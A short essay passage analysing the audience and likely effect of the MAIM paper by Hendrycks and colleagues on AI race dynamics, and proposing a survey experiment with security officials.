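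Hendrycks and colleagues chose this audience deliberately, because these officials would have to carry out any sabotage and could also stop a national race. A general appeal to humanity might have reached people with less power to act. But the choice made readers more likely to see superintelligence as a weapon.

No study appears to have measured whether the MAIM paper makes anyone more or less willing to race. The press articles don't show what officials decided, and officials began talking about a race too early for the paper to have prompted them. Researchers could learn more from a survey experiment in which they randomly assign security officials to read the passages on superweapons, the passages on losing control, or both, and then ask how fast their country should develop AI. If those who read both answered like those who read only about superweapons, that would be the first direct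 evidence that the paper advertises the prize.
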